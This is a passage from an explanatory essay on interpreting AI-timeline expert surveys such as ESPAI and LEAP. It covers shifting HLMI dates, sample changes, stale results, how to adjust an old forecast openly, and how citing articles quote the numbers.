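| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2022 round has two dates because reports of its result differ. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave 2059, and Portfolio repeats that date. Grace and colleagues later called 2047 "13 years earlier" than the 2022 result, which puts that result at 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding.

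If nobody changes their mind, the forecast date stays the same, but the number of years remaining falls by one each year. Between 2016 and 2022, the years remaining fell by eight, but six of those years had already passed, so the date moved only two years earlier. Over all four rounds, the years remaining fell by 27, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years passed between the first and last rounds, and the date moved 19 years earlier.

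A forecast quoted as a number of years away also becomes inaccurate sooner than one quoted as a calendar year. A journalist who copied "18 years" into an article in November 2026 would point readers to 2044.

Extending the series to the present is unreliable because the result depends heavily on the pace assumed. The last two gaps between rounds were each about 14 months long, and the date moved 13 years earlier in the first and five in the second. By November 2026, 23 months had passed since the 2024 answers. At the latest pace, the date would now be about 2034. At the average pace since 2016, it would be about 2037, and at the 2022–23 pace, it would be 2021, which has already passed.

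The series also suggests, though less strongly, that respondents react too slowly. The date has moved earlier three times in a row, and forecasts that make full use of the evidence shouldn't move in a predictable direction. But even if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

### New opinions or new people

ESPAI draws a fresh sample each time. AI Impacts counts 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, and few of them can have answered every round. An invented field of veterans and newcomers shows how easily a change of membership can be confused with a change of mind:

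| Survey | Veterans | Newcomers | Average chance of HLMI by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 people, 30% | 20 people, 60% | 36% |
| Second, if only the membership changes | 50 people, 30% | 50 people, 60% | 45% |
| Second, if everyone also becomes more confident | 95 people, 35% | 5 people, 65% | 36.5% |

In the second row, the average rises by nine points although nobody has changed their mind. In the third, everyone's answer rises by five points but the average hardly changes.

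The makeup of ESPAI's sample changed most between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts went from two venues to six, and the HLMI date also moved most between those rounds. Known differences between groups seem too small to explain the move. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so even if their share had grown by 20 percentage points, the combined date would have moved by only about two years. The wait also fell by 12 years under both forms of the question, from 29 to 17 among people given fixed probabilities and from 46 to 34 among those given fixed years. Most of the change in 2023 was probably a real change of opinion, and the release of ChatGPT between the two rounds is an obvious candidate for the cause. A fresh sample can't prove this, but recalculating the 2023 date using only respondents who published at the two original venues would be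 a useful check.

A matched panel avoids the problem by comparing people with their earlier selves. ESPAI's questions have had this treatment once, in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues put the original HLMI question to people who had already answered it in 2016. LEAP now does it on a larger scale. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute then compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times, and did the same for the public:

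| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

New members can't have caused these changes. The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, and the gap between the two groups shrank by half.

The averages also hide movement in both directions. Of the panelists who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than one. Some of those who moved may not have changed their minds, since anyone who converts a vague belief into numbers twice, nine months apart, will get somewhat different numbers. This noise mostly cancels in the mean, so the mean is a better guide to the change than the individual moves are.

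Matched panels also have weaknesses. LEAP has more than 360 experts and superforecasters, so around a quarter or more are missing from the comparison, and their views may have changed differently from those of the people who kept answering. Forecasting AI every month may also change panelists' opinions in ways that don't happen in the rest of the field. And the repeated question was about impact, so nobody can convert a rise of 0.20 levels into a number of years. ESPAI could keep using new samples to measure current opinion, and also invite a few hundred earlier respondents back each time to measure how views have changed.

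### How old a result is

A survey result starts to age on the day people answer. Respondents to the 2024 ESPAI answered in December 2024, but the results came out 21 months later, in September 2026. The survey FAQ from AI Impacts still listed them as forthcoming in October 2025. Anyone who looked up the newest ESPAI forecast in August 2026 would have found one based on answers almost three years old. The 2042 date published the next month reflects what respondents thought in December 2024.

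The simplest remedy is to give the fieldwork date with the number and use the past tense, as in "In December 2024, researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2042." That sentence will stay true, whereas "Researchers now expect HLMI by 2042" was already doubtful when the results appeared.

Academic papers make this mistake as well as newspapers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the median expert in AI Impacts' survey answered 2061. That date is from the 2016 round, and two later rounds had replaced it by February 2025. The same passage describes a survey of thousands of authors, which fits only the 2023 round, so it combines the 2023 sample with the 2016 result. It also says that "10% answered 2026", which apparently confuses a 10% *chance* with 10% of the respondents.

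An old comparison figure can also change a paper's message. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models ESPAI's question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and compared the results with the answers 1,321 researchers gave in 2023. The researchers' median was 5%, so the models' headline figure looks twice as high. In the 2024 round, published two months before Kauk's paper, the researchers' median was 10%, the same as the models' figure.

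When an old survey is the best comparison available, the writer should describe how it differs from the new one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does this well. It compares its audience with the researchers surveyed in 2023 and lists the differences between the surveys, including more than two years of progress in AI.

### Adjusting an old date openly

Adjusting an old forecast for the passage of time requires no opinion about AI. The averaged curve from 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that first 10% is ruled out and the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance by 2047 is then (50 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 44%. Time passing without HLMI therefore moves the forecast date later, and the date moves earlier overall only if evidence of faster progress outweighs this effect.

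Other adjustments depend on whether anything has happened since the fieldwork that the respondents did not expect. For example, Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of building a working payment site from scratch by 2028. If a system does this by then, an analyst who moves the HLMI date earlier because of it is counting progress the respondents had already expected.

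For the 2024 round, a list drawn up in November 2026 might begin with METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. If that is right, it matters a great deal for HLMI, since many forecasters doubt that AI can speed up its own development. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate, and METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. Well-specified tests also cover the part of research that machines do best.

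The list might also include Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. His forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people whose alarm Mother Jones describes form a small circle and have read the same reports. Their forecasts and METR's findings therefore can't count as independent. The 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI scored also showed that new benchmark scores don't determine how far to move a long-run date.

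The list should include evidence that points the other way, because an analyst who cites only the sources that moved earlier could make almost any adjustment look well supported. For example, Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while LEAP's panelists were raising their ratings of AI's impact. These two changes are compatible, since the Metaculus date can move later simply because months go by without any single system passing the question's list of tests.

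The last step is to quantify the adjustment. In the 2024 round, the probability of HLMI by 2042 was 50%, or odds of 1:1. An analyst might judge that the surprises since then are 1.5 times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2042 as if it doesn't. The odds then become 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. If she had treated METR's report, Kokotajlo's forecast and the general alarm as three separate pieces of evidence and multiplied by 1.5 for each, she would have reached 77%, largely by counting the same news three times.

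Nothing in the survey supports the figure of 1.5, and another careful analyst might choose 1.1 or 2, giving 52% or 67%. She should therefore report the survey result and her adjusted forecast separately. She could write: "Researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the chance at 50%. This forecast uses 60%, because AI seems to have sped up AI research more than they expected. The extra ten points are the analyst's judgment." A reader who distrusts METR's report can then use the 50% instead.

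### Which number gets quoted

Even a current, carefully pooled result can mislead readers who see only part of it. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles on Google Scholar that cited the 2024 preprint of the 2023 survey. Eleven gave no numbers from the survey, one gave dates for two narrow tasks, and one gave only the extinction risk. The other seven gave a date for HLMI, but only one of them also gave a date for FAOL.

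Seven papers are a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for six out of seven runs from 49% to 97%. But if the six papers that gave a single date had each had it chosen at random from the two, the chance of all six giving the HLMI date would be 1 in 64. The choice needn't have been dishonest, since the preprint's abstract gives the HLMI date first and "high-level machine intelligence" sounds more like human-level AI than "full automation of labor" does. But three of the six have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and an early date makes those risks more pressing. A writer who wanted to play down the same risks could just as accurately quote 2116, the date for full automation of labor.

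Adamczewski offers wording at three lengths to help writers give two points on the curve and the spread among experts instead of a single year. All three versions are based on his merged version of HLMI and FAOL. The longest says that the median expert considers automation of all tasks or occupations 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, and gives the range covering the "middle half" of experts for both years. The next keeps only the two points. The shortest says that full automation "is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

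The advice is sound, but the wording can be improved. At least one reader of the longest version couldn't follow it because she didn't know what a "middle half" was. It is clearer to say that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. The shortest version gives a range but omits the 40% chance, on Adamczewski's own curve, that automation comes outside it, before 2048 or after 2103.

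### One headline, three lengths

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported the 2023 round, and its headline put the event 20 years away, while the survey's HLMI date was 24 years away. The headline also gives only one point on the curve and leaves out the question about occupations. Many people read only headlines, so they would miss the article's mention of the 10% chance by 2027 and the assumption that science continues undisrupted.

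A replacement of about the same length could use the merged results, with the years rounded, which Adamczewski says loses nothing of value:

> Full automation unlikely by 2050 but probable by 2100, AI researchers said in 2023

These words hold up whether the merged answers are pooled by median or by mean. But they do depend on the merger, since for HLMI alone the chance by 2050 is slightly above half. A full sentence has room to keep the two questions apart:

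> AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 20% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2031, and an 80% chance by 2110. But researchers asked about every occupation gave much later dates.

A paragraph can also say who answered and how far they disagreed:

> In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it tried to reach. Their combined answers gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if nothing seriously disrupts science. Other respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task. They gave a 50% chance by 2116, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Individual researchers disagreed widely. Among those asked about the next 20 years, 15% put the chance for all tasks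 at 4% or less, and another 15% put it at 75% or more. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, the 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

All three versions stay close to what respondents were asked, as the corrected wording in *Introducing LEAP* now does.

### A record for any survey

An analyst who fills in a one-page record before quoting a survey will have the material for all three lengths, and colleagues can check or update the forecast later. If the published report doesn't give the information for an entry, the analyst should write "not reported" and ask the organisers. The adjustment comes last, on its own line, so that nobody mistakes it for the respondents' answer.

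| Entry | What to write down | Example: HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The definition, including cost, comparison group and whether the system must be in use | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers; feasibility only |
| Wording | The form of the question and any assumptions | Half got fixed years and half fixed probabilities; no major disruption of science |
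| Fieldwork | When people answered, then when the results came out | October 2023; preprint in January 2024 |
| Respondents | Who was on the list, how many replied and how many answered this question | Authors at six AI venues; 2,778 replied (15%); 1,714 answered on HLMI |
| Pooling rule | How the analysts turned answers into one forecast | A gamma curve for each person, then the mean probability for each year |
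| Result | At least two points on the curve | 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047, 80% by 2110 |
| Spread | How far respondents disagreed | Chance within 20 years: 4% at the 15th percentile, 75% at the 85th (fixed-years group) |
| Sensitivity | How the 50% date moves under other reasonable choices | 2040 or 2057 by form of question; 2073 if merged with FAOL; FAOL alone 2116 |
| Since then | Later rounds and surprises in both directions, with dates | 2042 in the December 2024 round |
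| Adjustment | The analyst's own change, its size and the reason | None |
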